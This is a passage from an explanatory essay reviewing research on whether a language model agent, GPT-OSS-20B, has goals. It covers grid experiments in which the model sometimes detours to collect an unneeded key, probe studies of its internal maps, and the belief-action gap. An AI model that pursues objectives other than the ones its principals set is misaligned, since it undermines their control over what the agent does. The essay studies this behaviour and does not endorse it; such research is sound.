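Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a simpler unwanted act and also examined the model's internals. They gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than favouring a particular direction.

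Some grids also contained a key. In one set, the model needed the key to open a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. In another, the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. In a third, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them.

| Grid | Picked up the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 100% | 100% |
| No door | 17% | 98.9% |
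| Two routes, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| Same two routes, no key | – | 75.5% |

When the model made a wrong move on the grids without a door, it moved towards the key 75 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of a pull towards the key than it may seem, because 97.2 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, which leaves few wrong moves to judge from. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually bring an agent closer to any given square, so random slips would go towards the key about half the time. A single deliberate detour would also add several wrong moves in the same direction.

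The two-route grids are also hard to interpret. A model unaffected by the key would take each route about half the time, unless something else led it to favour one. The drop in success from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent is about four runs in 100, which could easily be chance. Together, the results suggest that the key influenced the model, but they don't establish how strongly.

Moving towards the key could reflect a goal, if the model's goals include getting keys as well as reaching the goal square. It could reflect a bias, if the model's only goal is to reach the square but it overestimates the usefulness of keys. It could also be a habit, if a K on a map triggers a move towards it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal doesn't always override this association. That would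 fit either a bias or a habit. Alternatively, the prompt's explanation of what keys and doors do may have led the model to infer that it might need the key.

A goal with random noise can reproduce the pick-up rates. If picking up the key requires no detour on the two-route grids, odds of 67.3 to 32.7 imply that β times the key's value is about 0.72. If it requires a detour on the grids without a door, odds of 17 to 83 imply that β times the penalty for the detour is about 2.3. But this account uses two adjustable numbers to fit two observations, so it would have fitted almost any result.

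Further experiments could help to tell the readings apart.

| Reading | Prompt says the key is useless | A new symbol replaces K | The detour gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: wants keys | Still collects it | Still collects it | Collects it less often |
| Bias: overestimates its usefulness | Mostly ignores it | Still collects it | Collects it less often |
| Habit: responds to a K | Still collects it | Mostly ignores it | Little change while the K is in view |

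The predictions are rough, because a model with keys as its goal might still follow a prompt to ignore them, and a habit might be triggered by the word "key" instead of the letter.

### What the probes found

A *probe* is a small model trained to read information from another network's *activations*, the internal signals it produces while working. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to tell from GPT-OSS-20B's activations whether each square of a grid held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The best probe correctly classified 75.7 per cent of squares on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler, linear probe classified 39.1 per cent correctly, so extracting the information seems to require a more complex probe.

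The resulting maps were blurred. They usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but showed the walls less accurately. Arghal and colleagues therefore asked whether the model's mistakes would have been good moves if its map had been correct. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that inaccurate representations explain many of the failures better than a lack of goal-directedness does.

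This is useful evidence, because behaviour alone would not show whether a wrong move came from a false belief. But if a probe puts the goal in the wrong place, a wrong move has a fair chance of becoming right by accident. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87 per cent of moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. If the decoded map accurately recorded the model's beliefs, we would expect it to predict the moves better than the real grid.

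Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single most likely position discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. This supports their suggestion, although allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal.

The probes also detected signs of planning. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model began to reason and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Over the same period, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent. The researchers think reasoning may shift the model's activations from a general picture of the grid to the immediate choice.

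These results don't establish whether the key was a goal for the model or whether the model fetched it because of a false belief that there was a door. The researchers ran the probes on grids with a goal square and no key, and the probes had no category for keys. A probe for the model's belief about whether there was a door would have helped. If the model fetched the key mainly when its activations indicated a door that wasn't there, a false belief would be the better explanation.

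### Beliefs that do not reach the action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined the same model on a 9-by-9 grid with a locked door. They tried to separate three causes of a wrong move: a false belief about the situation, a preference for the wrong outcome, and a failure by the model to act on its beliefs and preferences. The model needed the key in this task, so the study doesn't test whether it would go after a useless one.

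They estimated beliefs with probes for the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They estimated preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, by giving each situation a value and assuming that the model chose among the next situations by the Boltzmann formula. The *belief-action gap* is then

max over a′ of E[value after a′] − E[value after the chosen action]

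where the expected values allow for uncertainty about the current situation. Suppose the probes give an 80 per cent chance that the agent is next to the door and a 20 per cent chance that it is elsewhere. If going up is worth 2 next to the door and 0 elsewhere, its expected value is 1.6. If going left is worth 1 in either case and the model goes left, the gap is 0.6.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's moves and its estimated beliefs and values fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes became less certain about where the agent was. In three examples, the model's output correctly described a wall blocking its way, but the model then tried to move into the wall. Missing information can't explain those moves, and few people would attribute them to a goal of hitting walls.

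However, the estimated values are a weak standard for judging errors. They predicted only 29.2 per cent of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A large gap may mean that the model failed to act on its values, or that the researchers estimated those values badly. The researchers also inferred the values from the model's moves by assuming that it usually chooses what it values. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

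Their interventions raise a further difficulty for finding goals with probes, because information that a probe can read may have little influence on what a model does, at least through the edits that researchers have tried. When they gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move from that decision and only 13 to 17 per cent to its original move. Editing its activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Yet a probe could read from the same activations how decided the model was.

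### Putting a name to the parts

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem is about a system's policy, so internal evidence still adds information that the theorem leaves out. Two systems with the same policy can work differently inside, as the two programs for the poker player Alice do. Researchers can also change one part of a system to learn what it does. If they altered an internal signal for the key's location and the agent went to the new location, they would know that this signal guides the agent.

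But that result would not show whether the agent seeks the key because of a goal, a bias or a habit, because a signal for the key's location would guide it in all three cases. Researchers would also have to find out what the signal affects. In an agent with a goal or a bias, it would probably affect a comparison between possible routes, while in an agent with a habit it might trigger a move directly. To tell the goal from the bias, researchers would need to know whether the agent values the key for itself or only because it expects the key to help.

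Even a complete wiring diagram could be consistent with the sign-flipped description. Suppose one component gives every route a number and another picks the route with the lowest number. The number may represent a cost, which the agent is good at keeping low, or a value, in which case the agent always makes the worst choice. The components are the same either way. Most people would call the number a cost because they assume that a working system is roughly competent, which is a premise about what counts as an error.

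Rajcic and Søgaard object to the search for internal goals on other grounds. They argue that different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by quite different means, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and gave the networks' weights to a probe. The probe did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned.

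That result shows only that this kind of probe failed. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which task it had learned, so the networks differed in a way that researchers could detect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probe's limitations may have contributed, though they got the same result with linear and non-linear probes. A probe of activations during a task, like the one Arghal and colleagues used, also has more information available than a probe of weights alone.

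Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that looking inside a system may not be enough to identify its goal. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, so its brain need not contain anything that stands for cheese. Whether its goal is cheese or yellow things then depends partly on its surroundings and on what it would do in a room full of lemons. Similarly, GPT-OSS-20B might contain a signal for "objects that help in games" and none for keys. Researchers who found that signal would still have to test the model in new situations to learn what else it responds to.

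Animals may not represent the goal itself. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task. They recommend watching AI agents in realistic simulations, with other agents and changing conditions, instead of looking for a stored goal. This would show whether an agent persists when someone blocks its usual route, which the developer of the coding agent needs to know. But an agent may behave differently outside the simulation, and the simulation still provides only behavioural evidence.
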